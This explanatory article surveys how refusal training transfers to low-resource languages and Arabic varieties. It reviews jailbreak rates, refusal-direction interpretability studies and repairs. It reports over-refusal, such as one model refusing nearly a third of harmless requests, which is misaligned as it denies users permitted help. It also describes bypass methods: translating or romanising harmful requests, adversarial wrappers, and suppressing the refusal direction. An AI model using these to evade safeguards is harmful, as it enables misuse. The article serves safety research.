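# Refusal Training in Low-Resource Languages, and How Counting Arabic as One Language or Many Changes Jailbreak Rates

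## Refusal training, low-resource languages and varieties of Arabic

Companies that release chat models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a bomb or emptying someone else's bank account. This refusal training relies mostly on examples in English, although the models can read and write dozens of other languages. Researchers have therefore asked how well refusals learned in English carry over to the same requests in other languages, especially those with little written text.

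A model that refuses an English request for instructions on forging a passport may not refuse the same request in another language. One would expect refusal to be weaker in Zulu, because the model has seen little Zulu text and probably few refusals in it. Refusal should hold up better in Standard Arabic, the Arabic of books and news, which has plenty of text. Moroccan Arabic, which Moroccans speak at home and type to their friends, is harder to predict. It shares a script and much of its vocabulary with Standard Arabic, which may be enough for refusal to carry over, but it is closer to Zulu in how little edited text it has. Any of these predictions can be wrong for a particular model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B complied with harmful requests more often in English than in translation.

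Their test set covers 60 languages, and others cover more. The data vendor Welo Data tested ten models in 79 languages, according to MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer*, and *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) cites a dataset by Lin and colleagues with malicious or illegal queries in more than 100. The world has several thousand languages, so most have probably never appeared in a safety test.

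### How a model learns to refuse

A chat model is trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection drawn largely from the web. It learns many languages this way and generally handles best those with the most text in the collection. After pretraining alone, the model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. The second stage, fine-tuning, uses a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, using example answers or preferences between answers.

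To train refusal with example answers, a developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a suitable refusal, and trains the model to reproduce the refusal. Neuwinger and colleagues add general instructions and harmless questions with helpful answers, so that the model also practices answering. They compute the training error only on the model's side of each exchange, so the model learns to write the refusals and not the requests.

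Preference training needs two answers to every request. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built RefusEU, a preference dataset for 12 European languages. Each item has a harmful question, a refusal marked "chosen" and a harmful answer marked "rejected". Llama-3.1-70B, instructed to refuse, wrote the refusals, and a copy of that model with its refusal behaviour removed wrote the harmful answers. The team kept a pair only if two classifier models both rated the refusal safe and at least one rated the other answer unsafe, which left over 4,000 pairs per language.

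The training method they use, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference point. If π is the model in training and π₀ the frozen copy, DPO pushes up the quantity

[log π(chosen) − log π(rejected)] − [log π₀(chosen) − log π₀(rejected)]

for each question in the set. Nothing in this formula, or in training on example answers, depends on English.

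Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a count by Röttger and colleagues in which 113 of 144 safety datasets contained only English. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that safety research centres on English, with a large and growing gap between English and other languages.

Part of the reason is that native speakers who will write and read harmful material all day are slow and expensive to recruit, as Neuwinger and colleagues point out. Machine translation is cheaper, but it carries over the English names and circumstances, so a translated set has no local extremist movements or slurs. The best translators are also now chat models with refusal training, and they may decline to translate a harmful request. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) ran into this in *Scaling Multilingual Safety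 and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* while preparing tests in 11 languages. Under one set of instructions, GPT-4o returned five unusable outputs, including refusal-like responses, when asked to translate 70 items into Thai. Neuwinger and colleagues avoid the problem by cutting the harmful phrase out of each request, translating the harmless remainder, and then filling the gap in the target language.

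So a refusal in Zulu or Arabic often has to come from cross-lingual transfer, where a model trained on a behaviour in one language also shows it in another without being trained to.

### Jailbreak rate and over-refusal

The usual measure of failure is the jailbreak rate, which most papers call the attack success rate (ASR). It is the share of harmful prompts that get a response judged harmful by a person or, more often, by another model. If a model gives harmful answers to 12 of 200 harmful prompts, its jailbreak rate is 6%.

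*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a benchmark of 18 languages, instead counts a response as a success for the attacker whenever the judge does not label it a refusal. It first discards responses that are too short or in the wrong language, but keeps fluent answers that miss the point. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in Zulu, refuses 60, gives harmful help with 25 and gives harmless, irrelevant answers to the other 15. Its jailbreak rate is 25% if only harmful help counts, but 40% by the *Minionese* rule.

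The gap between the two figures is likely to be widest in the languages discussed here, because the model understands them badly. Some studies therefore label confused answers separately. *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, sorts responses into jailbroken, refused and deflected. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) labels responses safe, unsafe or invalid, and reports only the unsafe share.

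The word "jailbreak" is also ambiguous, because researchers use it for two kinds of prompt. One is a plain harmful request translated into another language, such as the passport question in Zulu. The other is an adversarial prompt, which disguises the request to get past the refusal, for instance as a scene in a novel or as a game with its own rules. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) calls single prompts that rely on translation alone "jailbreak attempts". *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) also tests how refusal carries over from English, in this case to Somali, but it states that it proposes no attack and calls what it measures baseline refusal transfer. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists jailbreaking as one type of harm, alongside others such as intellectual property violations.

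Plain and adversarial prompts tend to come from different people, so a rate measured on one kind should not be used as the rate for the other. A Zulu speaker with bad intentions, or just a careless question, would type a plain request in Zulu. Someone who writes an adversarial prompt is deliberately trying to get past a refusal, and may have picked Zulu only because English failed. Neuwinger and colleagues separate the two to a fair degree. Their HarmBench prompts are single direct requests, while their WildGuardMix prompts already have an adversarial framing. They also test requests inside ten ready-made jailbreak wrappers, which raised the rate for some models and made no clear difference for others. Al Sahili and colleagues likewise translate separate collections for harmful requests, adversarial prompts and over-refusal.

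A jailbreak rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless prompts. A model that refuses every prompt in Zulu has a jailbreak rate of zero but is useless to Zulu speakers. Two more measures reveal this problem. Harmful-prompt refusal (H) is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, and benign refusal (B) is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses. In the earlier Zulu example, H is 60%, but the 15 stray answers mean that the jailbreak rate is not 100% minus H.

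Measuring B is hard because the harmless prompts have to resemble harmful ones, or the test is too easy. Neuwinger and colleagues fill the same sentence frame once with a harmful phrase and once with a harmless one. Safety experts who spoke the languages reviewed samples and agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so some of the refusals counted as over-refusal may have been reasonable.

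### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language has little digital text and little labelled data for training models. Researchers usually gauge the amount from the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or from its number of Wikipedia articles. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, distinguish this shortage of data from a shortage of tests made for the language and a shortage of institutions and annotators who could make them. The three often occur together, but a language can have one without the others. Of the 27 safety benchmarks in their review, only seven centre on low-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, finds fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for those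 of other multilingual regions.

The number of speakers is a poor guide to whether a language is low-resource. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, but Mustafa and Wu note that researchers commonly class it as low-resource. Ifebi and colleagues sort their 18 languages into four tiers by how much training data is available, and the lowest tier includes both Javanese, with tens of millions of speakers, and Scottish Gaelic, with tens of thousands.

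Whether a language counts as low-resource also depends on which languages it is compared with. Krasnodębska and colleagues put Polish and Czech in their low-resource group because they compare these languages with English, German and French, but Polish has much more text available than Zulu. A statement that models fail more often "in low-resource languages" can therefore refer to quite different languages from one paper to the next.

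*Minionese* puts Zulu in the fourth and lowest of its tiers, and Arabic in the second with Russian, Korean and Japanese. It has no separate entry for Moroccan Arabic.

### Standard Arabic, the dialects and Arabizi

About 411 million people speak some form of Arabic as their first language, and for almost none of them is that form Standard Arabic. They learn Standard Arabic at school. They read it in newspapers, official documents and most books, and hear it when a newsreader reads from a script. At home, in the street and in most conversation they speak a dialect, a regional spoken variety such as Egyptian or Moroccan. Linguists call this arrangement diglossia: a community uses one variety for formal writing and prepared speech, and another, substantially different, for daily life. ("Variety" is the neutral word for any form of speech or writing, whether one calls it a language or a dialect.)

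Arabic dialects can differ more than English readers may expect if they think of Glasgow and London. Speakers of neighbouring dialects mostly understand each other, but a Moroccan and an Iraqi who each speak their own dialect may struggle. Comprehension can also be uneven. Many Moroccans understand Egyptian Arabic easily because they grew up with Egyptian films and television, while Egyptians report difficulty with Moroccan Arabic. Speakers also mix Standard Arabic and dialect. An interviewer may ask a prepared question in Standard Arabic and add a spontaneous remark in dialect, and educated speakers shift between the two within a sentence.

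Because of diglossia, the Arabic dialects have hundreds of millions of native speakers but much less text for training language models than Standard Arabic, which is used for most books, newspapers and official records. People do write in dialect, especially in text messages and video comments, and some authors publish in it, but this writing is seldom edited and its spelling varies from one writer to the next. A count of "Arabic" web pages combines it with the far larger body of edited Standard Arabic, so a good score for Arabic as a whole is weak evidence of how much Moroccan Arabic a model was trained on.

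Much informal writing does not even use the Arabic script. Arabizi is Arabic written informally in Latin letters and digits, a habit from the days when phones and keyboards often lacked Arabic letters. The digits stand for sounds that the Latin alphabet has no letter for: 7 for the consonant ح, which it vaguely resembles, 2 for the catch in the throat that Arabic writes as ء, and, in Morocco, 9 for ق. The sentence "I love reading a lot" looks like this:

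| Variety | Arabic script | Approximate pronunciation | Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | أنا أحب القراءة كثيرا | ana uḥibbu l-qirāʾata kathīran | rare |
| Egyptian | أنا بحب القراية أوي | ana baḥebb el-ʾerāya awi | ana ba7eb el 2eraya awi |
| Moroccan | أنا كنبغي نقرا بزاف | ana kanebghi naqra bezzāf | ana kanbghi n9ra bzaf |

Only the first word, "I", is the same in all three rows. Egyptian keeps the Standard verb for "love" with a different prefix, while Moroccan uses another verb. "A lot" is a different word in each row. The three words for reading share a root and, in Arabic script, the letter q (ق). They lose that shared letter in Arabizi, because Cairo speakers pronounce it in this word as a catch in the throat, so Egyptians type 2 where Moroccans type 9. These spellings are typical, but another writer might choose others. Arabizi therefore differs from the output of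 a program that converts Arabic script to Latin letters by fixed rules. Ifebi and colleagues test something closer to that output, which they call transliteration.

ISO 639-3, the standard list of three-letter language codes, supports counting Arabic as one language or many. It classifies Arabic (ara) as a macrolanguage, an entry that covers several individual languages which other code sets treat as one. The Arabic entry covers Standard Arabic (arb), Egyptian Arabic (arz), Moroccan Arabic (ary) and more than twenty others.

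Safety tests have mostly had to choose whether to count Arabic as one language or several, and have done so without much discussion. Al Sahili and colleagues list Arabic as one of their 11 languages, and Ifebi and colleagues list it as one of their 18. A study that counts this way would either group the passport request in Moroccan Arabic with the one in Standard Arabic or, more likely, not include the Moroccan request at all.

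## How refusal learned in one language reaches another

To refuse the passport request in Zulu, a model has to read it, represent its meaning, recognise the harm, trigger a refusal and write an answer that refuses. These steps are a simplification, since a language model is one stack of layers that runs again for each piece of text it writes. But a low-resource language can disrupt each step in a different way, and whether refusal carries over from English depends on which step fails.

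### From request to answer

Models read text as tokens, which are chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A common English word is usually a single token, but an Amharic word may be split into many. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that people who write in non-Latin scripts pay up to 5.6 times as much for an equivalent exchange, because providers charge by the token. Fragments also give the model less information than whole words do. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and the Amharic answers often repeated the prompt, contained strings that were not words or came out in garbled script.

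A model can also process the words of a request without understanding their meaning. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) asked models for English summaries of harmful requests. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goal of 99.2% of the requests written in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, depending on the language. Larger open models and commercial models recovered 60.1% to 94.7% in those four languages. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that GPT-4 gave relevant answers in about 80% of cases in low-resource languages, compared with almost 100% in high-resource languages.

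Poor comprehension gives some accidental protection. In the main test by Nawal and colleagues, each harmful request came with a web page that the model could fetch. When the small models understood a request in one of the four rarer languages, they gave harmful answers about as often as in English (71.0% compared with 67.9%). When they did not understand it, they gave harmful answers 53.7% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the same requests in English. The rate probably stayed that high because the page was in English and contained direct help with the harmful task.

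The model must next recognise that the request is harmful and trigger a refusal. If either step fails, the model understands the request and helps, so nobody can tell from the output which step failed. Distinguishing the two failures requires measuring the model's internal state, which outsiders can do only if its weights are public.

A model can also fail when writing the answer. Nawal and colleagues used a model to sort the answers that their judge had labelled non-harmful. For the small models, 70.1% of these answers to English requests were genuine refusals. For Lao requests, only 23.3% were, and 71.2% were generic, confused or incoherent text. No human checked this sorting, so the shares are rough, but a low jailbreak rate in Lao is clearly due in large part to the models' poor ability in the language.

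### Mismatched generalisation

In 2023 Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described a general reason why safety training fails, which they called mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of input than safety training does, so a model can understand harmful requests in forms it has not learned to refuse. Their examples included requests in unusual encodings. A language that is present in pretraining data but nearly absent from refusal training fits this description.

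When Nawal and colleagues tested four commercial models from 2025 with web pages, the models fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, they fetched it 39.1% of the time in English and 73.3% in Igbo. The models could handle Igbo well enough to do the task, but they refused harmful requests less often in Igbo than in English.

If this account is right, the danger is greatest in languages that a model handles fairly well but in which it has seen few refusals. A model that barely reads a language has little ability in it that anyone could misuse. Getting better at a language could therefore make a model less safe in it, unless refusal improves at the same pace. The answers that models gave after fetching the page fit this account. In the commercial models, the share of harmful answers rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in the four rarer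 languages, while in the small models it fell from 64.3% to 52.7%. But these groups differ in many ways besides comprehension, including how their developers trained them to refuse.

### Are reward models no better than chance?

Lucas and colleagues argue that training a model to refuse directly in a low-resource language cannot currently work, because reward models are too inaccurate in these languages. A reward model scores candidate answers, and the developer then trains the chat model to write answers that score well. The reward model's accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing would get 50%. They report an accuracy of 49–50% in low-resource languages, and conclude that safety training after pretraining is "structurally ineffective" there.

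The number is hard to trace. *Breaking the Dual Curse* reviews 207 studies and reports no experiments of its own, and neither its abstract nor the caption of the chart that plots reward-model accuracy gives a source. The most likely source is *The Language Barrier*, which supplies the review's harm and relevance rates, but this is unconfirmed. That study tested both reward-based training and training on example answers in low-resource languages, and found little or no improvement from either. Because the reward model, test set and languages behind the number are unknown, it is a poor guide to reward models in general.

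Even an accurate figure would explain less than Lucas and colleagues want it to. A reward model that does no better than chance harms only the training that relies on it, and neither DPO nor training on example answers uses a separate reward model. It also doesn't explain why a refusal learned in English fails to appear in Zulu, since no Zulu reward model was used to teach that refusal. Oppong and colleagues cite work by Hong and colleagues in which English reward models improved safety in other languages, although they note that such evidence relies on literal translations and better-resourced languages.

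### The refusal direction

At each layer, a model represents a piece of text as a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the space of these numbers largely controls whether a chat model refuses. To find the direction, researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the model, average the activations of each group at the same layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other:

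r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

The result is a difference-of-means vector, r. A prompt's score is how far its activations lie along r, and prompts with high scores tend to be refused. Arditi and colleagues also found that strengthening this direction made models refuse harmless requests, while suppressing it stopped them from refusing harmful ones, so the direction has a causal effect on refusal.

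An invented example shows what might go wrong in Zulu. Suppose that, along the English direction, harmful English prompts score 8 on average, harmless ones score 2, and the model refuses anything above 5. If harmful and harmless Zulu prompts both score about 3, the model has not detected the harm. If the harmful ones score 4 and the harmless ones 1, the scores separate the two groups, but the model still answers both because neither reaches 5. Zulu requests may also use a different direction, in which case their scores along the English one mean very little.

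*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether languages share a refusal direction. The researchers machine-translated English prompts into 13 languages: German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Japanese, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. For each language, they used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute a direction and held out 572 harmful prompts for testing. All the prompts were plain requests.

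The English direction also controlled refusal in the other languages. Suppressing it raised compliance with harmful requests in every language. Suppressing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai had much the same effect, raising compliance to around 90% or higher wherever the model normally refused. The directions were also nearly parallel to one another. Strengthening the English direction in Gemma-2-9B cut compliance to 0% in most languages.

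The exception was Yoruba, where strengthening the refusal direction only halved Gemma's compliance, from 58% to 28%. Yoruba is also the only language in the set in which all three models in the main comparison complied with most harmful requests, and Wang and colleagues do not count it as "safety-aligned". Their claim that the direction is universal therefore applies only to languages in which refusal already works.

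To explain why refusal still fails outside English, the researchers measured how cleanly harmful and harmless prompts separate in the activations. They used the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means cleaner separation. The table gives the score for five languages and, in brackets, the share of harmful prompts that the model complied with.

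| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 (1.9%) | 0.39 (9.6%) | 0.31 (0.4%) |
| German | 0.22 (3.5%) | 0.24 (13.5%) | 0.29 (1.4%) |
| Chinese | 0.23 (11.9%) | 0.20 (14.9%) | 0.28 (3.1%) |
| Thai | 0.24 (10.0%) | 0.21 (21.0%) | 0.28 (4.5%) |
| Yoruba | 0.32 (82.9%) | 0.29 (74.0%) | 0.23 (56.6%) |

Harmful and harmless prompts separate best in English in all three models, and Wang and colleagues attribute the failures in other languages to weak separation. But on Llama and Qwen, the prompts separate better in Yoruba than in German, yet the models comply with harmful Yoruba requests many times as often as German ones. Wang and colleagues say the harmful Yoruba prompts form a tight cluster, which raises the silhouette score even though the cluster lies close to the harmless one. If so, the score is a poor measure of the distance between the clusters,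 which their explanation depends on.

### Rarer languages

The original study included only one clearly low-resource language, Yoruba, so it could not show whether Yoruba was typical. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The Belarusian results were much like those for the languages in the original study. The Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one and also controlled refusal in other languages. Strengthening the English direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts did not reliably control refusal in any language, including the one they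 came from.

Separation followed compliance more closely here. The separation score was 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian, 0.09 for Yoruba, 0.07 for Tajik and 0.05 for Bashkir. Wang and colleagues found higher scores for Yoruba in smaller models, so how well a language separates seems to depend on the model as well as the language. Ivanova also found that harm may register at different depths in different languages. The comparison used layer 30, where the English direction works best, but the Bashkir direction resembled the English one most at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction did at layers 20 to 25. Measuring only at the best layer for English can therefore miss a signal at other layers. Ivanova's results all come from one model and from machine translations that no native speaker checked.

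Oppong and colleagues did have native speakers correct their translations. They measured how much of the English direction survives in another language. If r(en) is the English difference-of-means vector and r(x) the one for language x, the retained share is

[r(en) · r(x)] / [r(en) · r(en)] × 100%

The dot stands for the dot product, so a language scores 100% if its vector is the same as English's and 0% if the two are at right angles. At layer 16 of Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, eleven of the twelve combinations of model and language scored below 10%, and six were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%, and native speakers also judged Llama's refusals comparatively good in Swahili. Mistral answered one harmful Swahili request helpfully and in good Swahili, so poor comprehension does not explain every failure to refuse.

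The same team wrote a second version of each prompt with local references, to test whether culture was the obstacle. The models represented the two versions almost identically, and neither version showed much of the English signal. The researchers call their evidence correlational, and warn that splitting words into fragments, especially in Amharic, may distort the measurements before refusal is involved.

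### Minionese and the effect of script

Ifebi and colleagues looked for the point of failure across all 18 languages of *Minionese*, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B. They paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar structure and length, so a model cannot use those features to tell them apart. For each language, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a prompt is harmful. They report its accuracy as AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

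In the upper three tiers, which include Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers on. The models still answered many harmful requests in the third tier. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the activations in that tier encode the harm but fall short of the threshold for refusal, like the Zulu prompts that score 4 in the invented example. In the lowest tier, the harm signal itself decays. Probes for Yoruba and Zulu performed close to chance in the late layers, and harmful and harmless prompts in Guaraní hardly separated.

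The team also measured the angle between the direction that encodes harm in English and the one that encodes it in each other language. The angle was 40 to 65 degrees for the best-resourced languages and 85 to 90 degrees for the rarest. This trend fits their account, but the angles near 90 degrees are weak evidence, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. A noisy probe would give the same result as a language that encodes harm differently. Across languages, a stronger harm signal correlated with a weaker refusal signal in Aya and Llama (−0.79 and −0.68), but with a stronger one in Qwen (+0.53).

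*Minionese* also shows that script matters separately from the amount of training data. It counts every non-refusal as a successful attack. By that measure, the attack success rate on Aya for Korean was 14% with ordinary translations and 98% when the same requests were written in Latin letters. Romanised Arabic reached 84% on Aya, although Arabic is in the second tier. Languages that already use the Latin alphabet showed no similar increase when their script was changed. French, which the team wrote partly in Cyrillic, scored 0%.

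Ifebi and colleagues suggest that romanisation destroys the harm signal before it reaches the refusal step. But their probe, separation and angle measurements all use ordinary translations, so this remains a guess. Yoruba also gives reason for caution, because it is normally written in Latin letters and romanising it should change little, yet Qwen's rate dropped from 75% to 0%. Perhaps the conversion damaged the text so much that Qwen said it could not help, and the judge counted that as a refusal.

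### Recognising harm without refusing

A probe can show that information about harm is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change something inside the model and observe the effect. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) did this in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, using Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). In those six, they also refused about 10% of benign prompts.

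The researchers computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above chance even in the weakest, but harmful prompts in the low-resource languages scored lower. Strengthening the direction restored many of the missing refusals, though the rarer languages needed more strengthening than the common ones.

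This is hard to reconcile with the tiny and sometimes negative shares that Oppong and colleagues report, since both teams tested Swahili and Amharic on Llama models. But they measured at different layers, and Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages, while Oppong and colleagues used English alone. They also used different prompts. Aziz and colleagues built on the dataset by Wang and colleagues, whose harmless prompts come from a general collection of instructions, so a direction might separate them from harmful prompts partly by topic. The matched pairs in *Minionese* reduce this risk for its upper three tiers.

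Aziz and colleagues then tried a repair that doesn't change the model's weights. A small classifier uses the activations to label each prompt harmful or harmless, and the system strengthens or weakens the refusal direction accordingly. They calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in each target language. The average gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts grew from 15 to 42 percentage points in Qwen, from 60 to 80 in Gemma and from 27 to 42 in Llama. If so few examples can restore so many refusals, the models must already have most of what they need to refuse in these languages. Lemofouet and colleagues describe another repair, by Liang and colleagues, which edits a small subset of the weights to move harmful requests in low-resource languages into the region that those in high-resource languages occupy. It reduced jailbreak rates in low-resource languages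 with almost no loss of reasoning ability.

*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) is the most detailed study of a single model, Sarvam-30B, which handles English and the major Indian languages and reasons in writing before it answers. In its middle layers, the direction for harm was nearly the same in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, although the English signal was over one and a half times as strong. The refusal formed in the last layers, along a different direction. Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its many specialist sub-networks, or experts. In the middle layers, five to seven of the ten experts most associated with harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. By the last layer, at most two were shared. Kompella and Mahajan suggest this may be why a shared recognition of harm leads to refusal in one language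 and not in another.

They also strengthened the harm direction at every step while the model wrote its answer. This turned 65% of its compliant answers to harmful requests into refusals, but affected only 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of the same size changed about 13%. That control matters because a hard enough push along the refusal direction will make a model refuse even harmless requests. The experiment shows that a stronger signal is enough to produce a refusal, but it does not prove that a weak signal caused the original failure.

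For languages that a model understands reasonably well, the evidence mostly points to a failure in the step from recognising harm to triggering a refusal. Interventions by Aziz and colleagues and by Kompella and Mahajan give this some causal support, though only in open models of 7 to 30 billion parameters. In the rarest languages, models also seem weak at recognising harm and even at comprehension, but the evidence for this is mainly correlational and comes from *Minionese*, Oppong and colleagues, and comprehension tests by Nawal and colleagues. The weak step also varies between models given the same prompts. Of the harmful requests that Gemma still answered after the repair by Aziz and colleagues, the classifier had mistaken 94% for harmless. Of those that Qwen still answered, it had correctly flagged 68% as harmful.

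## How often models comply with harmful requests in low-resource languages

In 2023, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about half of the harmful requests researchers sent it in Zulu, but to fewer than 1% of the same requests in English. Later studies have found both larger and smaller gaps, and some models comply more often in English than in any other language. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers used different models, languages and kinds of prompt.

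### GPT-4 in 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate AdvBench, a public set of 520 plain harmful requests in English, into Zulu and 11 other languages. They gave each request to GPT-4, translated the response back into English and labelled it by hand. A response counted as harmful if it engaged with the request, and as unclear if it was nonsense or neither helped nor refused. The table gives the results for English and six of the 12 translated languages.

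| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% |
| Standard Arabic | 3.65% | 93.85% | 2.50% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 80.77% | 5.96% |
| Guaraní | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |

Standard Arabic, which the researchers class as high-resource, did almost as well as English, with 19 harmful answers (3.65%) compared with 5 in English.

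Guaraní and Bengali have similar jailbreak rates, but for different reasons. GPT-4 refused four in five Bengali requests and fewer than one in five Guaraní ones. The Guaraní rate was still low because GPT-4 often misunderstood the requests. It often just named the language or translated the request into English. When asked to release a virus, it described what a virus is, and it took a "script" for hacking to be a stage play. Excluding unclear responses like these, 47% of responses were harmful in Guaraní, 76% in Zulu and 86% in Hmong. Yong and colleagues did not investigate whether the unclear responses were caused by bad translations or by GPT-4's weak grasp of these languages.

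The paper is best known for a higher figure, the 79% of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of four low-resource languages (Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Hmong and Guaraní). That figure is therefore not comparable with the rate in any single language. An adversarial English prompt that was popular at the time succeeded on 56% of the same requests, about the same rate as plain requests in Zulu, and produced more detailed answers than the low-resource languages did.

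Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, tested the same version of GPT-4 as Yong and colleagues. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine languages. On plain requests, GPT-4's jailbreak rate was 0.95% in English, 3.49% in Arabic, 6.35% in Swahili, 11.43% in Javanese and 12.7% in Bengali. For the five languages that both studies tested, the rates differ by less than one percentage point in Arabic, Bengali and Chinese, by two in Italian and by five in Thai, even though the prompts, translators and judges were different. The much higher rates that Yong and colleagues report are therefore probably due to the rarer languages they chose.

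The amount of text available in a language only roughly predicted the risk. On GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the jailbreak rate was 28.25% in Bengali and 7.94% in Swahili, though Deng and colleagues class both as low-resource. The rate in Thai, a medium-resource language, was 18.10%.

### Newer models

By 2025, plain requests in Bengali had largely stopped working on OpenAI's models. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, by Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, tested GPT-4o on the same 520 AdvBench requests. The jailbreak rate was 0.77% in Bengali, 0.19% in Arabic and English, and zero in Swahili and Telugu. GPT-4o also judged the responses, including its own, whereas Yong and colleagues had labelled them by hand, so the change of judge may explain part of the fall from 13% to under 1% in Bengali. AdvBench has also been public since 2023, so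 developers may have trained their models to refuse its requests. On HarmBench, a more varied set of 200 plain requests, GPT-4o's rate was 4.0% in English and 8.0% in Bengali.

The gap remained wide in open models. On AdvBench, Qwen2.5-14B gave no harmful answers in English but complied with 44.8% of requests in Swahili. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.7% in English and 51.9% in Bengali.

The gap between English and low-resource languages is sometimes smaller in larger models. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 on 1,400 harmful prompts per language, written in a range of attack styles. The 8-billion-parameter model complied with 0.6% of the prompts in English and about 34% in Latvian and Slovenian. The 70-billion-parameter model complied with 3.3% in English, 5.6% in Latvian and 7.4% in Slovenian. Size helped less in Telugu. Atil and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter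 Llama complied with 49.5% of the HarmBench requests in that language, compared with 50.0% for the small one.

Neuwinger and colleagues published the broadest recent test in October 2026. The table shows their results for six open models on HarmBench. The translated figure is an average over 60 languages, and the last column is the share of closely matched harmless requests that each model refused.

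| Model | Jailbreak rate, English original | Jailbreak rate, translated | Benign refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

GPT-OSS-20B has almost no language gap, but it refuses nearly a third of harmless requests. Qwen3.5-27B does about as well on harmful requests and refuses far fewer harmless ones, so the gap can be small without heavy over-refusal. The averages include many well-resourced languages, so they can hide a high compliance rate in the rarest ones. The translated prompts also replace some details of the English originals, so part of the gap may come from those changes.

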